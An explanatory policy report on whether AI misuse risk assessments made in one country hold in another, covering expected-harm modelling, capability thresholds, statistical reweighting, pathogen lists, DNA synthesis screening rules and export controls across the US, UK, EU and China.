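# Whether misuse risk assessments made in one country hold in another

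## What a misuse risk assessment contains and what changes from country to country

A misuse risk assessment is an estimate of the harm people could deliberately cause with a technology and a judgement on whether that harm is acceptable. Governments have long made such assessments for pathogens, chemicals and weapons components. Since about 2023, developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, have made them too, mainly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They usually use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model that trigger safeguards or stop its release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework of this kind in 2025. A handful of companies and institutes write most of the assessments,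 while people in nearly every country use the models.

In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its model Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's first CBRN threshold. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a model reaches that threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help, in a set of reference scenarios, to add expected harm "at severe scale". Suppose a regulator in Kenya has to use this finding to decide whether universities there may use the model. The tests of the model itself carry over well enough, since the model is the same in Nairobi and in London. But the finding also depends on assumptions about the attacker, a choice of scenarios, and a view of what counts as severe, and any of these may fit Kenya badly. An assessment *transfers* when its conclusion stays correct in a country other than the one its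 authors had in mind. To know whether it does, the regulator has to examine each part of the assessment separately.

### The expected-harm formula

Anterola and colleagues divide misuse into attack routes, such as phishing or ransomware against small firms. The expected harm of each route in a year is a product:

H = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success, in dollars for cyberattacks and in casualties for biological ones. To find what AI adds, they subtract the harm that the same routes would cause without it and sum over all routes:

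ΔH = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks the values with AI, and 0 marks the values without it. The result is the marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. AI can raise it through any of the three factors. A last multiplier accounts for how the developer releases the model. It equals 1 for public access through the developer's own service and falls below 1 when the developer vets its customers. It can exceed 1 for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

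If a model changes only the probability of success, the added harm on a route is N × h × (P₁ − P₀). A laboratory trial or a simulated cyberattack provides evidence only about P₁ − P₀, the change in that probability. Where attackers make ten times as many attempts, the same test result means ten times the added harm. This is the simplest reason why "below the threshold" can be true in one country and misleading in another, even when both countries agree about the model.

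Risk modellers broadly accept the point. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk that become risks only when combined with attackers and weaknesses in real systems. It also found no consensus on the best method for modelling such risks, so the formula should count as one serious proposal among several.

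### Who and what sets each factor

**Attempts.** *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), whose method Anterola and colleagues follow, splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year. AI can increase the number of attackers by drawing in people who lacked the skill, and the number of attempts by speeding up the work. But both numbers start from a local figure that depends on how many people have a motive, how well they can organise, and how likely the police are to catch them. Access to AI also differs between countries. Bengio and colleagues put usage above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These rates are weak evidence about attackers, since a determined group needs only one account.

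The attacker and the victim may also be in different countries. Ransomware gangs can attack a Kenyan hospital from anywhere in the world, so N for that route depends on policing outside Kenya's control. By contrast, someone who plans to release a pathogen in Nairobi has to be there or have help there.

An attack is a chain of steps, and P, the probability that it succeeds, is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. At the first stage, the barrier is mostly missing information, which a language model supplies easily. In the middle stages, it is mostly a lack of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn at the bench and seldom write down. At acquisition, the barrier is partly firms that screen DNA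 orders, and at evasion, it is disease surveillance and investigators. These last barriers depend on the country.

Because the probabilities of clearing each stage are multiplied together, national barriers affect how much a model adds to the probability of success, P. If a model raises the chance of clearing the first stage from a₀ to a₁, and the chance of clearing all the other stages is b, then P rises by b × (a₁ − a₀). If weak screening and surveillance make b five times as large in one country as in another, the same model adds five times as much to P in the first country.

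Such barriers are weaker than they look for two reasons. First, some stages can be completed by more than one route. An attacker who cannot order DNA, for example, might turn to a culture collection or a clinical sample. The probability of success at such a stage is one minus the product of the chances of failing on each route, so closing one route protects a country less than the simple chain implies. Second, Anterola and colleagues point to design software and laboratory automation, which are already eroding the physical barriers and may turn some of them into informational ones. As this continues, laboratory access will matter less and the model will matter more, so an assessor's division of P between model and place will go out of date.

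Uplift, the improvement in an attacker's chances that comes from using the model, also depends on the kind of attacker. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting and still lack practical skill, while organised groups can turn the same information into operational capacity. States gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a small gain can matter more for them. The review recommends separate uplift figures for each group of users.

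The evidence from cybersecurity does not support a rule of thumb for regulators such as "our criminals are less skilled, so they gain more from AI". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks by groups ranging from amateurs to leading state services. In these models, AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse, and no single factor in the formula drove the increase in risk.

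The **harm** from a successful attack depends first on the target, and AI may let attackers reach larger and better-defended victims. The other factors are local: hospital beds, stocks of medicine, backup systems, and how quickly emergency services notice that something is wrong. State capacity, a government's practical ability to detect, stop, investigate and recover from an attack, lowers both P and h. Societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, mainly lowers h.

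### Where legal remedies enter

The law affects all three factors. The prospect of prison lowers N by deterring some people from trying and keeping convicted offenders from trying again. Interdiction lowers P, for example when police seize equipment, customs officers stop a shipment, or a court orders a provider to close an account. Closing accounts does not work for open-weight models. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer who has published the weights can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. Recovery lowers h, for instance when a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer within hours.

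Compensation is a harder case because a payment from an insurer or a public fund moves a loss from the victim to somebody else. It lowers h if h counts the losses victims are left with, but not if h counts the loss to society, unless quick payment prevents further damage, such as the closure of a clinic. The estimate of worldwide cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues adopt covers direct losses, response costs and spending on defence, so a generous compensation scheme would barely change it. Two countries could use the same formula and data and still disagree about h because they have defined it differently.

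An assessor also has to consider how well remedies work in practice. A law against computer intrusion deters few people where the police have no forensic laboratory and no treaty allows extradition from the suspect's country. Some remedies also remain more effective than others as models improve. Murray, Barrett and colleagues ask their experts which defences would work however capable the model became. Reversing a bank transfer probably would, because it does not depend on how well the phishing email was written. Criminal investigation is more vulnerable, because AI may help attackers hide their identity and cheap automated attacks can be too numerous for detectives to investigate.

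Assessors know less about these local factors than about the model. When Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one ransomware scenario, the answers varied far more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the probabilities of success. The worldwide baseline for cyber harm comes from a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, each scaled up to the globe, together with figures on security spending. For most countries, the "without AI" half of the subtraction is therefore already extrapolated from other countries. Assessors have even less data in biology, where sophisticated attacks have been so rare that, as Anterola and colleagues concede, nobody can observe N, P or h, and experts have to estimate all three.

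### Estimating a risk and accepting it

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, and a risk threshold on how likely and how severe the harm would be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example of a risk threshold: a model must not increase the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but think capability thresholds are the ones testers can check reliably. They recommend setting the tolerable risk first, working out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and then basing decisions on those capabilities.

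This is sensible advice, but deriving a capability threshold from a tolerable level of risk requires a risk model, and the model needs values for N and h. Those values describe a particular country, or an imagined average of countries, so elsewhere the same level of capability corresponds to a different level of risk. Risk and capability thresholds are also easily confused. The Gemini threshold, for example, is worded in terms of expected harm, but the tests behind such findings measure ability.

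Estimating a risk is also different from deciding what to do about it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standards in separating risk analysis, which determines likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, which compares the result with criteria the organisation fixed beforehand. Two releases in April 2026 illustrate the difference. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole chain in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI placed its model above the company's "High" threshold for cyber capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the stronger result triggered no action under that policy. As Zhang notes, Anthropic still kept the model from general release over cybersecurity concerns.

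An acceptance criterion is the rule an assessor uses to decide whether a risk may be taken. One such criterion is a risk threshold. Under others, a risk is acceptable once the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, uses the best available technology, or has the consent of those affected. Koessler and colleagues observe that numerical limits vary between industries and jurisdictions (American aviation rules, for example, allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours). Whoever sets a limit has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make these decisions, and it is hard to see why the decisions made in a company's home country should bind another country.

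An estimate of added harm can therefore hold in a second country even if the decision based on it does not. Two countries with similar criminals, police and hospitals may face the same added harm from a medical model, but if one has very few doctors, it may reasonably accept that harm while the other refuses. They may also decide differently because one tolerates less uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those companies made a precautionary decision without a firm estimate, so a regulator who adopts their conclusion also adopts their level of caution.

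Conversely, a country may face four times the harm estimated in another and still rightly reach the same decision, because both figures are far below its limit or far above it. Whether a decision carries over depends on the margin between the estimate and the limit. In their own calculations, Anterola and colleagues reject unrestricted public access to the strongest cyber models at every plausible baseline, but their conclusion on access for vetted customers depends on the values they assume. A regulator abroad could adopt the first conclusion with some confidence. If assessors report only that a risk is below the threshold, and not how far below, the regulator can't tell whether their conclusion would hold under other plausible baselines.

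### Reweighting results for another population

Part of the difference between countries is a difference in who the attackers are, and for that part statistics offers a remedy. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to carry a causal effect from an experiment over to a population in which nobody has run the experiment. In their example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can take the effects from one and the ages from the other:

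P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The left side is the probability of outcome y in the new population when everyone receives treatment x. The right side sums over the subgroups z, which here are age groups. The first term is the experiment's result in each subgroup, and the second, with the star, is that subgroup's share of the new population.

For misuse, the treatment is access to a model and the outcome is success at a task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, a design that suits the method. The trial found at most mild uplift, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose access to a model raises students' success by 20 percentage points and experts' by 5, for a trial average of 12.5 points. In a country where nine in ten plausible attackers resemble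 the students, the average becomes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 points. In a country where eight in ten resemble the experts, it is 8. The same test results would therefore put the first country above a threshold of 10 points and the second below it.

No census of would-be attackers exists. The epidemiological paper *From Subgroups to Population Composition* (2026) suggests computing the average for a range of shares, such as 0%, 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%, and publishing the whole series. A regulator could then see at what mix of attackers the verdict changes, and ask whether the national mix is plausibly on one side of that point.

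Reweighting fails when the experiment never included a group that matters in the new country, because there are no results for that group to reweight. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) describes two usual responses. Researchers can restrict the question to the groups they tested, which no longer answers what the decision-maker asked, or they can ignore the characteristic that separates the groups, which is safe only if that characteristic hardly affects the result. Uplift studies often have this problem. One trial in the same list found that access to AI multiplied accuracy by about four among 57 novices, but it has no results for people with training, such as a dismissed microbiologist. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), most laboratory studies will probably recruit college students, who are already motivated and familiar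 with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, notes that some organisations may test their own employees, or only people with a security clearance, and that both groups may know more than many real attackers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also lists heavy reliance on participants from rich Western countries as a threat to generalisation.

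A subtler failure occurs when the subgroup label means different things in different places. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't influence the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill differ in age, so they respond differently to the treatment. Educational labels in AI policies can fail in the same way. Anthropic's policy, as Zhang quotes it, describes an attacker with a basic technical background, for example an undergraduate science degree. That degree may include hundreds of hours of lab work in one country and almost none in another. If lab experience determines how much a model helps, uplift for science graduates will differ between the two countries, and a regulator can't correct for this by reweighting the result to match its own share of graduates.

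The formula also assumes that the populations differ only in their make-up and that the process leading from treatment to outcome is the same in each subgroup. Misuse assessments rarely meet this condition. It fails for a complete attack because police, customs officers and firms that screen DNA orders directly affect the outcome. A supervised trial in a university laboratory leaves all of them out, so its result, reweighted for the local mix of attackers, can at best supply the probability for the laboratory stage of the chain. The regulator in Nairobi would still need Kenyan values for the other stages, the number of attempts and the harm.

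## Biosecurity rules: pathogen lists and screening of DNA orders

An attacker has to acquire a pathogen before using it, and governments were regulating acquisition long before anyone worried about AI. They restrict who may keep dangerous organisms, ask companies that make DNA to check their orders, and punish people who acquire pathogens as weapons. These rules vary a good deal between countries, so pathogens are harder to acquire in some countries than in others.

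### Who may hold a dangerous organism

The American rules grew out of a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with ties to white supremacists, obtained plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. No law stopped him from owning the bacteria, so prosecutors had to charge him with wire fraud. Congress introduced controls on transfers in 1996 and added controls on possession after the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. A laboratory that wants to keep one of the several dozen "select agents" must now register with the federal government, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. The law excludes people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives, unlawful drug users and most nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. When deciding what to list, officials must consider how contagious an organism is, how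 badly it harms people, and whether treatments and vaccines exist.

Britain's list is Schedule 5 to the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. Laboratories must notify the Home Office before they keep a scheduled pathogen, and the police can inspect their security and ask who has access. The Act lets the Home Secretary bar individuals, rather than excluding fixed categories of people.

The European Union has no common list of this kind. Its Directive 2000/54/EC sorts organisms into four risk groups to protect workers. The groups depend on how an organism affects a healthy worker, how readily it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. The directive doesn't require anyone to vet employees for links to terrorism. Member states make their own security rules. France requires authorisation for a list of microorganisms and toxins, and Denmark issues licences through a dedicated biosecurity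 agency.

China also uses four categories but numbers them in the opposite order to Europe, with category 1 the most dangerous. Category 1 includes organisms that cause very serious disease, as well as any microorganism that scientists have not yet found in China or that China has declared eradicated. The Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and "special biological agents", and forbids private individuals to buy or hold them.

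These rules differ in whom they treat as a risk. American law bars people with a disqualifying record, British law relies on the police to judge individuals, and Chinese law excludes anyone without an institutional affiliation.

### One bacterium on four lists

*Brucella melitensis* is a bacterium that infects sheep and goats. People catch the disease it causes, brucellosis, from raw milk or infected animals. Brucellosis can cause months of fever but seldom kills, and a long course of antibiotics usually cures it.

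The United States removed the bacterium *Brucella melitensis* and two close relatives from its select agent list in January 2025. Researchers had complained for years that the controls slowed their work on livestock vaccines, which matter to ranchers around Yellowstone because elk and bison there carry one of those relatives. Britain still has all three on Schedule 5, although British flocks are free of *B. melitensis*. The EU places it in risk group 3 of 4, for organisms that cause severe disease but for which treatment or prevention is usually available. China places *Brucella* in category 2, so laboratories need official approval to work with it, even though the country records tens of thousands of human cases a year. Chinese officials have reason to be strict about laboratories, because in 2019 bacteria escaped from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou and more than 10,000 people tested positive.

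A country where a disease is common may have less reason to list the pathogen, because laboratory controls there keep fewer people away from it and obstruct more legitimate work. A country without the disease may have more reason, because few of its doctors have seen a case and its farmers could lose their disease-free status and export markets in an outbreak. Past attacks explain little about the listing of *Brucella*, since nobody appears to have used it for terrorism. However, the American military loaded a related species into bombs in the 1950s, which probably helps to keep it on lists concerned with weapons. All of these systems treat the smallpox virus as among the most dangerous, even though a vaccine exists, because it has been extinct in nature since the 1970s and most people now have no immunity.

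The American decision on *Brucella* made sense given American hospitals and ranchers. It would be a poor guide for a country where patients can't get six weeks of two antibiotics. In the 2004 edition of its laboratory biosafety manual, the World Health Organization (WHO) told each country to draw up its own classification of pathogens, taking account of immunity and the availability of treatment locally. The 2020 edition puts more weight on assessing the particular work a laboratory does. In 2024 the WHO updated its guidance on laboratory biosecurity, which covers theft and deliberate misuse, and added advice on AI and on protecting laboratories during wars and disasters. None of this is binding, but it is easier to apply across countries than any national list because it gives each country a method for reaching its own decision.

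### How a supplier screens an order

Laboratories can now order custom DNA, so rules about physical stocks of bacteria and viruses no longer cover every source of pathogens. Screening of orders by DNA suppliers is meant to cover this additional source.

The supplier first compares the ordered sequence with known genomes. Under the 2024 American framework, which the government has since replaced, a sequence was "of concern" if its best match belonged to a regulated organism, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Sequences identical to one found in an unregulated organism were exempt. Dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so without this exemption suppliers would spend much of their time investigating legitimate orders.

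Suppliers used the select agent list to decide which organisms counted as regulated in domestic orders. For foreign orders, they used the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that may need an export licence and draws on the list agreed by the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries. *Brucella melitensis* is still on the Commerce Control List but not on the select agent list, so under that definition its genes would have been of concern only in foreign orders.

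Suppliers could screen for what a sequence does instead of which organism it comes from, which would make national lists matter less. The US Department of Health and Human Services, in its guidance for suppliers (HHS, 2023), started with regulated organisms but wanted screening to expand to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Screening by function would require much more biological knowledge, though, because researchers don't know what many genes do.

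Rules on checking customers also differ. Under the HHS companion guide, suppliers should verify that a buyer is legitimate if the order contains a sequence of concern or is for certain benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the laboratory. The American policy of November 2026 makes customer verification a general condition for approved suppliers. The European Commission has proposed that sellers check who customers are and why they need a "biotechnology product of concern", according to *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026), by the consultancy IQVIA. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body, would move this decision from companies' compliance staff to the state. Its opinion on the proposal (EESC, 2026) recommends that authorities license the end users, much as they do for chemicals that can be turned into illegal drugs.

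If the sequence or the customer raises a concern, a member of staff has to **escalate** the order by asking what the material is for, seeking confirmation from the buyer's institution and, if doubts remain, refusing the sale and reporting it. Finally, the supplier keeps **records**, which do little to stop an attack under way but help investigators find out afterwards who bought what, and so support the criminal law.

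It is hard to say how much all this lowers an attacker's chance of success. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applied to the companies that screen, 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of companies would have an effective check. This figure is a goal, and it is a share of companies, not orders. Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't tell which suppliers are lax. That is sensible, but it means a regulator can't expect to learn from public documents how strong the barrier is in another country.

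### What is binding in late 2026

A study by the research institute RAND compares the costs and benefits of three policies for the EU: voluntary guidance, conditions on public research money and procurement, and a mandatory EU-wide rule. Britain has guidance, the United States has funding conditions, and the EU is considering a mandatory rule.

The United States has repeatedly changed its policy on screening DNA orders. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. President Biden then made screening a condition of research funding, and in 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and comes fully into force in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees.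 What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) using systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the older arrangement relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves.

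An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It therefore fits poorly with AI companies' assessments, in which the typical attacker is a novice working alone, who presumably has no federal grant. The policy would hinder such a person only if suppliers chose to screen all customers. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the policy, Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that they will, while Drew Endy of Stanford doubts whether NIST will get the money to carry out its role.

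Closing the gap requires an act of Congress. Bills are pending in both chambers, and in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The AI companies have an interest in this because the weaker screening is, the more preventing misuse depends on the safeguards in their models.

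**United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA in October 2024. The guidance is not legally binding, but separate legal controls apply to Schedule 5 pathogens and to exports.

**European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) proposed a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 EU countries. The Commission said national screening rules were "divergent or absent", which raised companies' costs and weakened prevention. Chapter VIII covers misuse, and an annex lists the products that would be controlled. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal includes screening and reporting duties and a biosecurity advisory group, whose tasks would include watching for risks from AI models used in biology.

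For now the screening rules are a proposal, and European suppliers follow national rules where there are any. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve the regulation that contains them. National health ministers held only a first policy debate on the regulation on 16 June 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports. The same day, they agreed their position on a separate directive in the package, which covers genetically modified microorganisms and organ transplantation. The Commission has also planned a second Biotech Act, on industrial biotechnology.

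China's Biosecurity Law imposes binding registration duties and bans individual buyers, but it does not set out a procedure for screening DNA sequences. Some Chinese suppliers follow the voluntary protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association. The ban on individuals serves part of the same purpose as customer checks in other countries, provided suppliers and inspectors apply it and the item is on the control list.

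A country's choice among these policies also reflects what it is willing to give up. RAND counts as a drawback any legitimate research that scientists delay, alter, abandon or move abroad. A country with a large biotechnology industry has more such research to lose, while one with a single public-health laboratory may lose less money but still be badly affected by a month's delay.

### Two orders across a border

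Suppose a veterinary institute in a country without screening rules orders a *Brucella* gene from an American company to develop a cheap test for infected goats. Its own country's law doesn't require it to explain the order. If it has no American grant, the new funding policy doesn't require the company to screen the order either, although many companies would. American export controls do apply and may require a licence. The supplier, and perhaps an American licensing officer, will therefore decide whether the order goes ahead using an American list and American ideas of what a legitimate laboratory looks like.

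That can lead to mistakes. The institute may have no website and no biosafety committee to vouch for it, yet it needs the gene more than most American buyers do because the disease is common in its country. If the supplier refuses, the harm falls on farmers who had no part in the assessment. A supplier who is too trusting could instead sell to someone who misuses the gene, and most of that harm would probably also fall on the buyer's country.

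American rules can also govern a foreign order through the buyer. Once the policy is fully in force, a university laboratory in Ohio with a federal grant may buy DNA only from an Adherent Supplier, so a supplier in a country without rules has to meet American standards or lose the sale. But if the buyer is a private American company, the funding policy does not apply to it, and the foreign supplier may decide for itself whether to screen.

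The American assessment affects other countries because foreign suppliers value American customers and foreign customers value American suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market may spread screening around the world without much diplomacy. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a bill introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would strengthen this effect by covering every supplier that sells to American customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to cover suppliers' sales to foreign customers too. That would extend the rules to orders from the veterinary institute's country, which would gain little from the bill unless suppliers applied the same checks to all their customers.

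When neither the buyer nor the supplier has any link to a country with biosecurity rules, no one's risk assessment governs the order. Market pressure can shrink this part of the trade but may never eliminate it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in Wang's report that the American policy applies only inside the United States. She considers screening necessary but one tool among many, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which reduce the harm from an outbreak whatever its origin.

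### Criminal law and its uneven reach

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has almost 190 member states. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify, and it has no list of organisms. Because the rule is based on purpose, it applies equally to *Brucella* in Britain and in China, and it covers organisms that are not yet on any list.

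*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that international non-proliferation law covers synthetic DNA, and that states are obliged to adopt controls, which should include screening. If so, many governments are failing to meet an existing duty, and few act as though they accept it. All 27 EU countries belong to the convention, but the European Commission found that some of them had no screening rules.

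The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member state to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. But individuals can be imprisoned only under national law, and no inspectorate checks whether members have passed such laws. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to outlaw the manufacture, acquisition, possession and use of biological weapons by non-state actors, and to account for and secure the materials involved.

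Most states now have some criminal prohibition on biological weapons, but fewer have detailed rules on securing and accounting for pathogens. A Security Council committee lists the measures each country has adopted, but a listed law may never have led to an investigation, so fewer states may be able to enforce such a law than have one. The WHO's Joint External Evaluations, voluntary reviews of a country's readiness for health emergencies, come closer to measuring practice. They score laboratory biosecurity and cooperation between health and security authorities, but not whether a prosecutor could win a case.

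When the law prevents attacks, it does so mostly by letting the police act early, since a long sentence may not deter someone who expects to die carrying one out. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made ricin, a plant toxin, for an attack. Intelligence services had noticed his purchases, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. Arrests this early require an offence that is complete before anyone is hurt, and officers who can recognise it.

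Pathogen lists also affect what a prosecutor has to prove. For a select agent, an American prosecutor can base a case on the defendant's lack of registration. For *Brucella melitensis*, which has been taken off the list, the prosecutor has to show that the defendant had no peaceful purpose or intended to use it as a weapon, which is harder. In many countries, prosecutors have to prove purpose for every organism, because the state has no register of who may hold what.

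Legal penalties are severe in almost every country that has them. Britain and the United States allow life imprisonment for biological weapons offences, and Chinese law allows the death penalty in the gravest cases of illegally making, trading or storing pathogens. But if an American supplier reports a suspicious foreign buyer to the FBI, any arrest depends on the authorities where the buyer lives. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so a gap in the buyer's national law can also protect the buyer from prosecution in the supplier's country.

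## Export controls: judging users by country and end use

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. They mostly cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. They let a government block a shipment to a suspicious buyer abroad even if it can't arrest that buyer. Officials grant or refuse the licence according to who wants the item and where they are, so this kind of misuse assessment is meant to produce different results for different countries.

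### How officials assess an export

A fermenter is a tank for growing microorganisms. Vaccine makers need fermenters, and so did Iraq's biological weapons programme in the 1980s. An American company with an order for a 50-litre fermenter first checks a control list, which covers sealed fermenters of 20 litres or more. It then checks the destination. It needs a licence to export to a customer in Kenya but not to one in Germany, because the United States waives the requirement for members of the Australia Group, which include Germany but not Kenya. American officials treat membership as a sign that a country has strong export controls of its own and is less likely to let the fermenter be passed on to someone else, so the licence requirement for Kenya doesn't depend on their suspecting it of anything.

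If the company needs a licence, an official looks at the end user (the buyer, its owners and its past conduct) and the end use (what the buyer intends to do with the fermenter). An order for one fermenter is plausible from a vaccine institute with staff to run it, but not from a trading company with no laboratory. The official can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale.

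In export control assessments, the threat actor is usually a foreign state or its armed forces. A state weapons programme already has microbiologists, money and time, and may lack only equipment, whereas the novice in AI companies' assessments lacks the skill to use a 50-litre fermenter. A licensing official therefore learns very little from a trial in which students attempt laboratory tasks with and without a chatbot. The official needs to know whether a particular buyer would make weapons or supply someone who would, and the answer can differ between two institutes in the same city.

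### How four governments sort buyers

The United States judges users largely by country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts close partners and members of the international export control arrangements in Country Group A. Group D contains countries that raise concerns about national security or about nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes, and its subgroup D:5 covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, institutes and people that exporters need a licence to supply, even with items they could sell freely to others in the same country.

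Ownership can matter as much as location. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose parent company is based there. BIS also began to require licences for such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but excluded qualifying buyers with American headquarters. If a Malaysian hospital group and the local branch of an American one ordered the same chips for the same purpose, only the Malaysian group would need a licence.

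The European Union has one dual-use regulation and one control list, but 27 national authorities issue the licences. They can require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer may want it for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. For surveillance technology, they consider whether the buyer might use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. In that case the threat actor is the buyer's government and the victims are its citizens. Member states can add national controls, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for advanced chipmaking machines.

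British officials apply eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, some of which amount to written acceptance criteria. For example, ministers should refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the item for internal repression or in a serious violation of the laws of war. Other criteria cover regional stability, diversion, and whether the purchase would strain a poor country's economy. In September 2024 the government suspended about 30 of some 350 licences for exports to Israel, mainly for equipment that Israeli forces might use in Gaza, and left the others in force.

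China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, also makes officials weigh the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The law's standard is "national security and interests", which is wider than security alone, and the law allows China to retaliate against countries that abuse export controls to harm it. Regulations on dual-use items followed in 2024. The newsletter Geopolitechs traces part of them to American rules on goods that foreign companies make with American components or technology. Those rules have effectively kept ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese customers. Under the Chinese version, the commerce ministry can decide whether to require a licence for comparable goods. Both sets of rules let one government impose its assessment on another country's companies.

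### Shared lists and separate licences

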